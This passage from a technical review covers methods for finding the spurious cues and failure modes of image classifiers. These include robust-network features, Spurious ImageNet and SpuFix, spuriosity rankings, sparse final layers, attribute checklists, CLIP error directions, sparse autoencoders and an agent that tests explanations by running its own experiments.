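The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering clean accuracy, which rose slightly but within the variation between runs. But the test adds the same kind of noise as the training did, in much the same places, so part of the gain may come from the network learning to handle noisy backgrounds. Saliency regularisation alone, which adds no noise during training, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points. Photos of ducks on dry land would better test whether a network had stopped relying on water.

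### Photos that show only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for photos that contain the cue but not the object, whereas a noise test damages the cue and leaves the object intact. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make a classifier predict the label. Several classifiers, for instance, label a photo of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it. Test accuracy can't reveal this error if the test set has no photos of feeders without birds. A harmful feature can also cause errors on photos of another class, as when a classifier mistakes a fountain for a fireboat because both have jets of water.

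Salient ImageNet had missed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this to its use of single neurons, which often duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had the same five photos. For "groom", four neurons had similar photos and heatmaps, but narrow majority votes labeled three of them spurious and one core.

Ranking by average contribution may have hidden the feeder too. The feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photos. A neuron that added 5 to the score in those photos and nothing in the rest would have an importance of 0.75, so it would rank below a neuron that added 1 to the score in every photo.

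Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look at how photos within a class differ from its average. Let $u_j(x)$ be neuron $j$'s contribution to the class score, and $\bar{u}_j$ its mean over the class. They find the principal components $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ of these contributions, and compute how much each one adds to the score:

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big( \sum_j v_{lj} \Big) \sum_j v_{lj} \left( u_j(x) - \bar{u}_j \right)$$

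Here $v_{lj}$ is the entry for neuron $j$ in component $l$. The values of $\alpha_l(x)$ for all the components add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The components are at right angles to each other, which makes it less likely that several of them pick out the same photos.

Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and change it to raise $\alpha_l$, to see what a component responds to. The grey image contains neither a bird nor a feeder, whereas a feature attack on a hummingbird photo only exaggerates what is already there. If the result shows a feeder without a bird and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. The robust network they used for this was trained to withstand several kinds of attack.

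One researcher spent about 13 hours reviewing ten components for each class in ImageNet, and a second checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Salient ImageNet has 630, but its criteria were less strict.

Spurious ImageNet contains 75 real photos for each of 100 of these features, taken from the nine million photos in OpenImages. Two people had to agree that each photo showed the cue but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the wrong label. A classifier's score is the chance that it has higher confidence in the class for a random photo of the real object than for a random photo from this set. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

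The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, while standard networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.748 and 0.882. The photos were chosen because they fooled some classifiers, so these scores don't measure how often classifiers mistake feeders for hummingbirds in general. The robust network also helped select the photos, which probably lowered its score. A network can score well and still make many errors. One large network scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to over 70% of the photos, all of which showed handwriting without a quill.

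The repair, called SpuFix, requires no retraining. It subtracts whatever the spurious components $S_k$ add to the class score:

$$s_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = s_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\left( \alpha_l(x), 0 \right)$$

This raised the robust network's average from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered its accuracy on ordinary test photos by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of that loss desirable, because in some test photos labelled "puck" the puck isn't visible, so the network could only have been right for the wrong reason. Standard networks gained less from an adapted version of the repair. ConvNeXt-L, for example, rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

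This test is partly circular, because SpuFix suppresses the same components that Neuhaus and colleagues used to find the test photos. They therefore collected 30 more photos of feeders, canal-side buildings or US flags without using a network to find them. The robust network labelled 21 of these "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" before the repair and seven after it. The sample is small, but the large improvement doesn't depend on how they built the main set.

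### Ranking ordinary photos by their cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, kept the neurons from Salient ImageNet but gave up the noise. They object that noisy photos may not show how a classifier behaves on real ones, that the results change with the noise settings, and that some classifiers have trained on noise and others haven't. They look instead for ordinary photos in which the cue happens to be strong or weak. For each photo in class $c$, they average the activations of the class's spurious neurons $S(c)$, after putting them on a common scale:

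$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{j \in S(c)} \frac{R_j(x) - \mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}}$$

Here $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$ over the class. Photos of otters in water rank near the top of their class, and photos of otters on land rank near the bottom. The spurious gap is the classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photos minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked.

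Across the 357 affected classes, all 89 classifiers tested did worse on the low-ranked photos, typically by 10 to 30 points. Because the photos are real and come from the validation set, this test avoids two weaknesses of the noise tests. However, it is less controlled, since photos of otters on land may differ from photos of otters in water in other ways, such as how much of the animal is visible. Any such differences also affect the gap.

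In 15.7% of the classes, the average gap was negative, so classifiers did better without the cue. The gap for "car wheel" was −54.2 points. Its spurious cue is the body of a car, which is a core feature of ImageNet's car classes, so a photo that shows more of the car is more likely to get a car label, which isn't really wrong. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked photos contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. Smaller negative gaps could be due to chance, since each class has only ten photos at either end.

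The low-ranked photos also help with attributes that have no clear location. Wang and colleagues trained a new final layer on the robust network's features to sort celebrity portraits by hair colour. For some neurons, the heatmaps highlighted the face, which isn't very informative by itself. But the people in the top-ranked photos appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom-ranked photos of another, which suggests that a classifier could learn to associate skin colour with hair colour. This partly answers Singla and Feizi's concern about race, although someone still has to notice the pattern.

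To reduce the gap, Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five networks, using the 100 lowest-ranked training photos from each affected class. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photos per class did not close the gap. The same neurons defined both the training photos and the gap, so the result doesn't show that the networks stopped using cues those neurons don't detect.

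Wang and colleagues also tried retraining each network on photos it had originally got wrong. This reduced the gap much less and lowered overall accuracy considerably more. They suspect this is because errors have many causes, including wrong labels, while a low-ranked photo is unusual mainly in lacking the cue. The comparison of gaps favours their own method, since their ranking defines the gap, but the larger loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the ranking.

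## Do one model's features explain another model's errors?

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that features from a separate robust network are "attributes of the data" and that the classifier under study may not use them to represent a photo. They call their analysis correlational and propose causal studies as future work.

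### Association, representation and cause

Someone who reads the purse rule might conclude that the classifier has trouble with missing buckles. That could mean any of these:

- Association: the classifier mislabels purses without a buckle more often than purses with one.
- Representation: the classifier's own activations contain information about whether a photo shows a buckle.
- Cause: the classifier mislabels some purses because they have no buckle, and would label them correctly if they had one.

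To establish an association, an analyst needs new photos, a reliable record of which ones show a buckle, and the classifier's predictions, but doesn't need to look inside the classifier.

Researchers usually test whether a model represents an attribute by training a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's activations. If the probe works on photos it hasn't seen, the activations contain the information, but the model's final layer may not use it.

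Showing that an attribute causes errors requires an experiment that changes only that attribute, either in the photo or in the activations. Singla and Feizi's noise test is a rough version of this experiment. An attribute can even cause errors without being associated with them overall, if it mostly appears in photos that are otherwise easy to classify.

When a robust network's features are used to diagnose its own errors, we know the network represents them because its final layer takes them as input. Using the features to diagnose a different network requires evidence that that network represents them, and separate evidence that they explain its errors.

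Associations seem to carry over between models. Wang and colleagues found that their 89 classifiers tended to have large spurious gaps in the same classes, and they conclude that bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method. Adversarially trained models had the smallest gaps, whereas they should have had the largest if the rankings had only reflected the robust network's own biases.

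### The blind spot

A standard classifier can use non-robust features, which adversarial training discourages. If one of these features leads the classifier to a wrong label, the robust network may have no neuron that responds to it, and Barlow then has no corresponding feature to split on.

Barlow might also report the wrong attribute. Suppose one brand of camera leaves a faint texture in its photos, the texture causes a classifier to make errors, and sellers mostly use this camera to photograph purses on white tables. A robust network that ignores the texture could still have a neuron that detects white backgrounds. Barlow would find a real association between white backgrounds and errors, but replacing the tables would not prevent the errors.

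Research on adversarial attacks comes closest to measuring this blind spot. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered an image until a ResNet-50 gave it nearly the same penultimate activations as an unrelated target image. They then ran the altered image and the target through a different, standard network and compared its activations for the two. These should be similar if the second network responds mainly to the patterns that the ResNet-50 uses, and should differ if it also responds to other patterns.

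They used ten ResNet-50s, trained with $\ell_2$ limits from 0 (standard training) to 5, and 9,900 image pairs for each. The table shows the average cosine similarity in some of the twelve standard networks they tested, for five of the limits. The last row averages the published figures for all twelve.

| Standard network | Limit 0 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 | Limit 3 | Limit 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
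| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The match is best for slightly robust networks, and most of the improvement has disappeared at a perturbation limit of 3, which is the limit Barlow uses. Springer and colleagues suspect that very robust networks ignore many of the non-robust features that standard networks use.

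Part of the drop may have occurred because the altered images matched their targets less closely to begin with. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, and robust networks resist this kind of search.

A standard network is no better as a source of features. The match was worse at a limit of 0 than at a limit of 3 in eight of the twelve comparisons, so using another standard network's neurons would probably leave a blind spot too. A network with a limit of 1 might be better than either, if people can still name its features.

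A standard classifier probably responds to much of what a robust network detects, and to other patterns as well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* describes a test in which a standard classifier labelled CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from the features of other networks. The results suggest that it shares more of the features of robust networks than of another standard network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard classifiers are also likely to share non-robust features, because they learn from similar data. If so, many of them could make the same errors for reasons that robust features don't reveal.

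None of these experiments counts errors on ordinary photos, so we don't know how often the blind spot matters. In most settings, Barlow finds valid failure modes for fewer classes in the standard model than in the robust one. A blind spot would produce that result, but so would a threshold that favours models with more errors.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. Within a label group such as "purse", an analyst could train a model to predict the classifier's errors from the robust network's 2,048 features, then test it on new photos. The classifier's own penultimate activations determine every one of these errors, because its final layer computes the answer from them. The errors the model couldn't predict would give only a rough idea of what the robust features miss, since it could succeed through coincidences like the white tables, or fail because it had too few photos to learn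 from.

### Translating between models

If two networks represent photos in similar ways, a simple formula should convert one network's activations into the other's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, tested this with a linear map. Let $f_s(x)$ be the source network's activations for image $x$ and $f_t(x)$ the target network's. They chose the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ to minimise the average squared error over $N$ ImageNet training images:

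$$\min_{W,b} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left\| W^\top f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \right\|_2^2$$

The map was evaluated using $R^2$ and retained accuracy. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the target's activations that the map predicts on new images. Retained accuracy is the target's accuracy when its final layer receives the converted activations, divided by its usual accuracy. If the target normally scores 75% and scores 60% with the converted activations, the retained accuracy is 80%.

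The networks included standard ResNets, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, several versions of CLIP, and robust ResNet-50s with $\ell_2$ limits of 0.25, 1 and 3. The maps between many pairs had an $R^2$ above 0.6, and the target network often kept most of its accuracy when given converted activations. About a fifth of the training images were enough to learn a good map. Maps from CLIP to other networks did worse, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to CLIP having fewer activations.

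These results make it plausible that a standard classifier represents many of the attributes that a robust network detects, but they don't show this for any particular attribute. An $R^2$ of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and a pattern that causes errors could be in that part. Retained accuracy depends only on information that helps predict labels. Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map directly for ImageNet classification. This version did about 5 points better than the ordinary map on tasks related to ImageNet but 11 points worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and hair colours. Two networks can therefore share the information needed to predict labels and still differ in how they represent other attributes, such as collars.

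The map also lets an analyst test for an attribute by name. CLIP converts text and images into comparable vectors, so once the map has placed a classifier's activations in CLIP's space, the analyst can measure how close a photo is to a phrase. Moayeri and colleagues did this for 28 attributes with a standard ResNet-50. On average, a photo with an attribute scored higher than a photo without it about 80% of the time. The scores were most reliable for parts of objects and least reliable for colours.

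*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds on this work with maps in both directions. It also notes that CLIP's text and image vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so a phrase is an imperfect substitute for photos of the thing it names.

An analyst using Barlow could apply the same idea to a single feature by trying to predict the robust network's "dog collar" activation from the standard classifier's 2,048 activations, using only photos of dogs. A poor fit would be a reason to doubt that the classifier represents collars in a way its final layer could use.

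### Are robust networks alike?

Ordinary photos can make two networks seem more alike than they are. One network might respond to dogs' ears and another to their fur, and both would activate on the same photos because dogs have ears and fur. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022), Haydn Jones and colleagues addressed this by rebuilding images to contain only the features a given network uses. On these images, networks with different architectures were much less similar than researchers had thought, but the similarity increased with robustness.

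*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures largely agreed on which changes to an image leave the penultimate activations the same. Agreement was lower between adversarially trained and standard networks, the relevant pairing when an analyst uses Barlow on a standard classifier.

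Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the idea more widely in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, using four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, the penultimate-layer activations became more similar as the $\ell_2$ limit rose to 3. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, similarity for ordinary photos increased significantly on only one of the four measures.

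As robustness increased, pairs of networks gave the same label to fewer photos. Klabunde and colleagues traced this to the final layer. When they replaced each network's final layer with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often, even though each became less accurate.

This is mildly reassuring for Barlow. It uses the robust network's features but not its labels, so a different robust network might lead to similar rules on ImageNet. Salient ImageNet may depend more on the choice of network, because Singla and Feizi used final-layer weights to pick the five neurons for each class.

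Similar representations don't guarantee matching neurons, however. One of the measures, linear CKA, compares two tables of activations, $R$ and $R'$, with one row per photo and each column shifted to have a mean of zero:

$$\text{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F \, \|R'^\top R'\|_F}$$

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $R'$ is a rotated copy of $R$, the score is 1. Suppose one network has one neuron for collars and one for grass, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of those two features and one for their difference. The two networks can score 1, even though an analyst would find a collar neuron only in the first.

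### Changing the second model's activations

Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious components in a robust network and developed a repair, SpuFix, that removes their contribution. To apply SpuFix to another classifier, they had to find the direction in that classifier that corresponded to each component. They used this match to change the classifier's answers, so their work bears on what causes those answers as well as on what the two models represent.

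As before, $\alpha_l(x)$ is how much spurious component $l$ adds to the robust network's class score. Let $\tilde{u}(x)$ be the list of contributions that the other classifier's neurons make to its own score for that class, and $\bar{\tilde{u}}$ its average over the class. The matching direction is

$$b_l \propto \sum_{x} \left( \tilde{u}(x) - \bar{\tilde{u}} \right) \alpha_l(x)$$

where the sum runs over the class's training photos. This is the direction that varies most closely with the robust component. For hummingbirds, it would point towards whatever the second classifier's activations have in common when a feeder is visible. SpuFix then removes the positive part of its contribution to the class score.

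The adapted repair helped standard classifiers somewhat and had little effect on their ordinary accuracy. These classifiers therefore represent something related to the cues, and their scores depend on it. The gains were small for some classifiers, perhaps because the direction captured only part of their response to the cue. The direction may also include things that tend to appear with the cue, such as the flowers around a feeder.

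### Making the classifier itself readable

An analyst can avoid the translation problem by examining the model under study directly, but the size of its final layer makes this difficult. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every class score uses all 2,048 features, so the layer has about two million weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the network's features but replaces its final layer with one in which most weights are zero.

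They fitted the new layer with the elastic net, an established statistical method. For a single numerical target $y$, with the activations of $N$ images in a table $X$, it solves

$$\min_{\beta, \beta_0} \frac{1}{2N} \|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 + \lambda \left( \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha \|\beta\|_1 \right)$$

The first term measures how badly the weights $\beta$ fit the data, and the rest penalises large weights. For classification, a loss suited to labels replaces the squared error. The sum of absolute weights, $\|\beta\|_1$, is what produces zeros. With one feature of variance 1 whose covariance with the target is $c > 0$, the best weight is

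$$\beta = \frac{\max(c - \lambda\alpha, \, 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a feature with a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.36, while one with a covariance of 0.05 gets exactly zero. When features are strongly correlated, the squared term spreads weight among them, which keeps the solution stable.

A very large $\lambda$ sets every weight to zero, and lowering it lets features in gradually. Wong and colleagues solved the problem for a series of $\lambda$ values and plotted accuracy against the number of features per class. They found that an ImageNet layer could remain accurate with only about 20 features per class. For the rest of the study, they used the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

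The table shows how much accuracy remains when each class can use only the ten features with the largest weights.

| Network | Original layer, all features | Original layer, top ten | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.23% | 28.99% | 59.99% | 45.82% |

With the sparse layer, the top ten features account for nearly all of the standard network's accuracy, whereas with the original layer they would leave out much of what the network uses.

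Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the network's answers. Crowd workers saw pictures of five features that the network used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They picked which of three photos best matched the features. With the sparse layer, workers chose the photo to which the network gave the highest probability for that class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer and 33% expected from guessing.

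### Does it work for standard models?

Singla and Feizi's claim that this method can't be used to analyse the failures of standard models is wrong as stated. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to standard networks, and by one measure the method worked better on those than on robust networks. The top ten features kept 97% of the standard network's accuracy but only 76% of the robust network's.

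The criticism has some basis, though. Wong and colleagues agree that feature visualisations of standard networks are often hard to interpret, and they put visualisations of robust networks in their main text for that reason. The workers' 63% may therefore not carry over to a standard network. Features can also be named without visualisation or a robust network. In another test, workers looked at photos from two different classes that strongly activated the same feature, and described what the photos had in common. Singla and Feizi make the fair objection that photos from two classes can share several attributes, and that the workers had no highlighted region to show them which one mattered.

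Another limitation is that the new layer changes the classifier. The standard network loses 1.8 points of accuracy, and the sparse and original versions may disagree on many more than 1.8% of photos. Analyzing the sparse version explains the original's errors only where both make the same mistake for the same reason. The simplest solution is to deploy the sparse version instead of the original.

Because the features belong to the classifier, an analyst can also change them directly. Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse version's ImageNet errors. Crowd workers who looked at these photos judged the top feature for the wrong label to be present about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

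The 30% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the wrong label leads by only 0.1, removing almost any feature that favours it will correct the answer, whether or not the model was wrong to rely on that feature. It would be useful to compare this figure with how many correct answers the same treatment makes wrong.

They also edited photos by hand. Adding a chain-link fence could make the network predict "ballplayer", and adding water could make it predict "snorkel". Sometimes the edits also changed the prediction of the version with the original layer. This is direct evidence that the network uses the fence and the water, though the published examples don't show how often such edits change the prediction.

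### Testing the dog collar

Barlow's rule for Rhodesian ridgebacks shows how an analyst could separate the three claims. According to the rule, when the standard ResNet-50 predicts "Rhodesian ridgeback", it is more often wrong if the robust network's "dog collar" feature is low.

To confirm the association, people would mark which dogs wear a collar in new photos with this predicted label, and the analyst would compare the false-alarm rates for dogs with and without collars.

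To test whether the standard network represents collars, the analyst would train a probe to detect them from the network's activations. The analyst should test the probe on ridgebacks and similar dogs but train it on other breeds, because otherwise it could succeed by recognising breeds that often wear collars.

The causal test is to edit the collar and watch the score for "Rhodesian ridgeback". The expected results depend on how the classifier uses collars, if it does at all:

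| Edit | Collar raises the score | Collar lowers the score | Collar has no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the collar from a real ridgeback | Score falls, and some become misses | Score rises | No change |
| Add a collar to a false alarm | Score rises, and the error remains | Score falls, and some errors disappear | No change |

A missing collar causes false alarms only if the collar lowers the score. Barlow's rule is compatible with all three columns, since collars may simply be more common on ridgebacks. As a control, the analyst should make an edit of similar size elsewhere, such as repainting a strip of fur on the dog's back, to check whether the classifier reacts to signs of editing.

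An activation change can then check whether the effect passes through the classifier's representation of collars. The analyst averages the difference in penultimate activations between photos with a collar and the same photos with the collar edited out, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$. If $h$ is the activations for a photo with a collar and $\mu$ is the average for photos without one, the change is

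$$h' = h - \left( v \cdot (h - \mu) \right) v$$

This sets the activation along $v$ to its usual value for a dog without a collar and leaves every other direction alone. The lead of "Rhodesian ridgeback" over another label changes by

$$-\left( v \cdot (h - \mu) \right) \left( (w_{\text{ridgeback}} - w_{\text{other}}) \cdot v \right)$$

where each $w$ is the list of final-layer weights for that label. If the two factors are 2 and 0.3, the lead falls by 0.6, which would reverse an answer that had been ahead by 0.4. The change has to be made in the standard network. Setting the robust network's collar feature to zero would only test the robust network.

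If the probe detects collars but neither intervention changes the answers, the classifier represents collars without using them here. If only the image edit changes the answers, $v$ probably misses part of the classifier's response. If only the activation change does, this suggests that $v$ also encodes something else, such as how close the camera was to the dog.

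## When do other sources of attributes work better?

The dog-collar test starts with an attribute from a robust network. An analyst could also get attributes from a checklist, a set of captions, a dictionary learned from a model's activations, or a vision-language model that suggests what is going wrong.

| Source | Who supplies the names | Human work | What it can miss | Location in the image | Usual check |
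| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust neurons | People who look at the visualisations | Naming a few neurons per class | Patterns the robust network ignores | Coarse heatmap | Error rates on the same photos |
| Checklist | Researchers, in advance | Labelling every photo | Differences within a category | None | Repeat labelling of a sample |
| Error direction | A list of candidate captions | Writing the captions | Anything the captions leave out | None | Held-out photos |
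| Sparse autoencoder | People or a language model, afterwards | Naming the entries | Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct | Usually a patch | Switching entries off |
| Multimodal system | A language model | Very little | Ideas the model never proposes | Sometimes a box | New or edited images |

### Checklists written by people

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos and 12,000 training photos using 16 factors, such as pose, background, lighting and whether something blocks the object. Trained annotators compared each photo with three typical photos of its class, ticked the factors that made it different and explained the difference in words. The typical photos were those that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence.

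Annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of the validation photos, since few photos share either. For most of the analysis, the researchers therefore kept only the factor that best matched each written explanation. They then computed an error ratio for each factor:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on photos with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

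The equivalent ratio for Barlow is a leaf's error rate divided by the base error rate. For purses with a low "buckle" feature, it is 41.79/30.85, or 1.35. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios of 2.02 to 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type or breed), so it misclassified about a third of the photos with each attribute.

The same three factors were most associated with errors across 2,200 models, with only small differences between architectures and training methods. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found somewhat larger differences. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten factors, including texture and shape, and worse on pose and partial views. Some of these weaknesses may come from ImageNet itself, because the accuracy of its original labels varies across the factors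 much as the best models' accuracy does.

A fixed checklist makes it easy to compare models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found, for instance, that randomly changing colours during training made a ResNet-50 more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose. Barlow is less suited to this because it builds a new tree, often with different features, for each class and model.

The disadvantage is that the checklist's categories are broad. Annotators' one-word summaries included "grass" and "trees", which the checklist covers only under "background". An engineer who learns that a classifier fails on unusual backgrounds still doesn't know which backgrounds to photograph. Each class also has only 50 validation photos, so the researchers reported results for 17 broad groups, such as "dog" and "vessel", rather than single classes like "purse".

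People's attributes can also describe a classifier's activations. Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, used three collections that already had a list of attributes for each class, including one with 200 kinds of bird and 312 attributes. They fitted a matrix $W$ so that the score

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^\top W \varphi(y)$$

is highest for the right class. Here $\theta(x)$ is the classifier's activations for photo $x$, and $\varphi(y)$ is the attribute list for class $y$. Multiplying the activations by $W$ then gives a predicted list of attributes for the photo. When an attack made the network label a painted bunting "herring gull", the predictions changed from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head". A separate object detector located the attributes in the photo.

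The bird in the attacked photo still has a red belly, so these attributes describe the network's activations, whereas Barlow's describe the photo. It is also not very surprising that activations leading to "herring gull" match a gull's attributes, since the researchers fitted $W$ to link the two. A later study of the same collections, *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019), found that when an adversarially trained network labelled an attacked image correctly, the predicted attributes also matched the true class. Both studies concern errors that attackers cause, so it's unclear how well the method would explain ordinary ones.

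### Directions that separate errors from successes

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, start from the errors and find words for them afterwards. They run held-out photos of one class through CLIP. They then fit a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two groups with as wide a margin as possible. The two groups are the photos that the model under study got right and the ones it got wrong:

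$$g(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

Here $e(x)$ is the photo's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1. A negative $g(x)$ means the SVM predicts an error, so $w$ points from the hard photos towards the easy ones.

To describe this direction, they score a list of candidate captions. Let $r$ be CLIP's vector for a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and $c$ the vector for a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The score is

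$$w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\|c - r\|_2}$$

Subtracting $r$ removes what the general caption already covers. The caption with the most negative score describes the hard photos.

Jain and colleagues first tested this on problems they had deliberately introduced. They trained a classifier to judge age from celebrity portraits that overrepresented older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the photos that the SVM flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed many of the training photos of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption for that subclass got the most negative score in 80% of the classes, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five captions.

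The method was also applied to ImageNet with nothing planted. It linked errors on red wolves to coat colour and errors on tench to whether a person was holding the fish. Accuracy was lower on the photos closest to the "hard" captions than on those closest to the "easy" ones.

The SVM's accuracy on held-out photos measures how consistent the errors are, and it rose with the strength of the planted correlation. This makes it a better check than Barlow's average leaf error rate, which rises with almost any split.

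However, the SVM gives only one direction per class, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several failure modes. *Domino* (2022) can find more than one because it groups the photos using both their image-text vectors and the model's errors. It then writes a description of each group, but some descriptions don't make sense. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) excluded those when it measured how often models failed on the groups described.

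Rezaei and colleagues object more generally to using distances in a network's representation. In two collections with known attributes, they found that photos with many attributes in common could be far apart, and that photos close together might have none in common, so they search combinations of tags instead. One classifier's accuracy on apes fell from 86.23% to 41.88% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" all applied. Accuracy was higher when only one or two of the three did.

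CLIP also isn't adversarially trained, so the SVM might separate errors using a pattern that people can't see. The best caption would then name the wrong attribute, as Barlow might with the white tables.

### Dictionaries learned from a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of attributes in advance. An analyst can train it on the model under study, and so doesn't have to check whether that model uses the same features as a separate robust network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on the activations for individual image patches and treats the resulting features as hypotheses about the model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, remained competitive on images unlike the training data.

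A sparse autoencoder's entries aren't always easy to interpret. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Several entries corresponded to recognisable parts of an aircraft, and Sharma tested some of them by blurring patches of the photo and by suppressing the entries. Other entries mixed several meanings, and their locations were coarse. A robust network's heatmaps also show location only coarsely.

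*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a dictionary to remove a spurious attribute that people have already labelled. It compares each entry's average activation on photos with the attribute, $D_A$, and on photos without it, $D_{\bar{A}}$. It selects entry $j$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau$$

and then sets the selected entries to zero. An analyst could turn this into a search for failure modes by comparing errors with correct answers instead, then confirming the selected entries on new photos.

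*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) separates these two steps in a study of false alarms from vision-language models used to find construction workers at risk of being struck by machinery. The study ranks dictionary entries on one set of data by how well they detect workers, excavators and the relation between them, then evaluates the entries on held-out data.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to remove the human judgement as well. It maps how concepts inside a vision transformer relate to one another, then looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that would rarely appear with it in unbiased data. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds. It is hard to decide automatically what counts as unbiased, because that depends on where people will use the classifier.

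### Models that propose and test explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, a system that runs its own experiments. A multimodal model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and writes a conclusion. A second copy of Claude then describes images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, usually finishing in two to four rounds.

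SAIA's answers were checked on 130 artificial models built with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when there is no beach. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods. When the dependence was strong, it judged SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, a modest lead given that equally good methods would each win half the time.

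Li and colleagues also built ten models with two dependences each. SAIA found both in 80% of cases when the model required both attributes together, but in only 20% when either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The multimodal model's expectations made SAIA's descriptions less accurate for unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Current multimodal models are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they may still overlook explanations that seem unlikely.

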